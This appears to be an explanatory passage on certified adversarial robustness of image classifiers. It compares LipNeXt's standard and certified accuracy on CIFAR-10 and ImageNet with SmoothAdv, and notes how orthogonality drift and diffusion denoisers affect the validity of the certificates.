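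On CIFAR-10, a LipNeXt model with 512 million parameters, trained with extra generated images, reached 92.7% standard accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.42. The best SmoothAdv model had a higher certified accuracy of 68.2% at the slightly larger radius of 0.44, but a lower standard accuracy of 86.2%.

Larger models may narrow the gap. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but increasing its depth beyond 64 layers gave no improvement. On CIFAR-10 without the generated images, a larger model did worse at radius 0.42 than a smaller one because it overfitted.

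These certificates also depend on accurate arithmetic. LipNeXt updates its matrices with an approximation that slowly makes them less orthogonal, and it corrects them after each pass through the training data. Any remaining error could let the scores change slightly faster than the proof assumes.

Putting a diffusion denoiser in front of such a network would void the certificate, because nobody has a useful bound on how much the denoiser can magnify a small change in its input.
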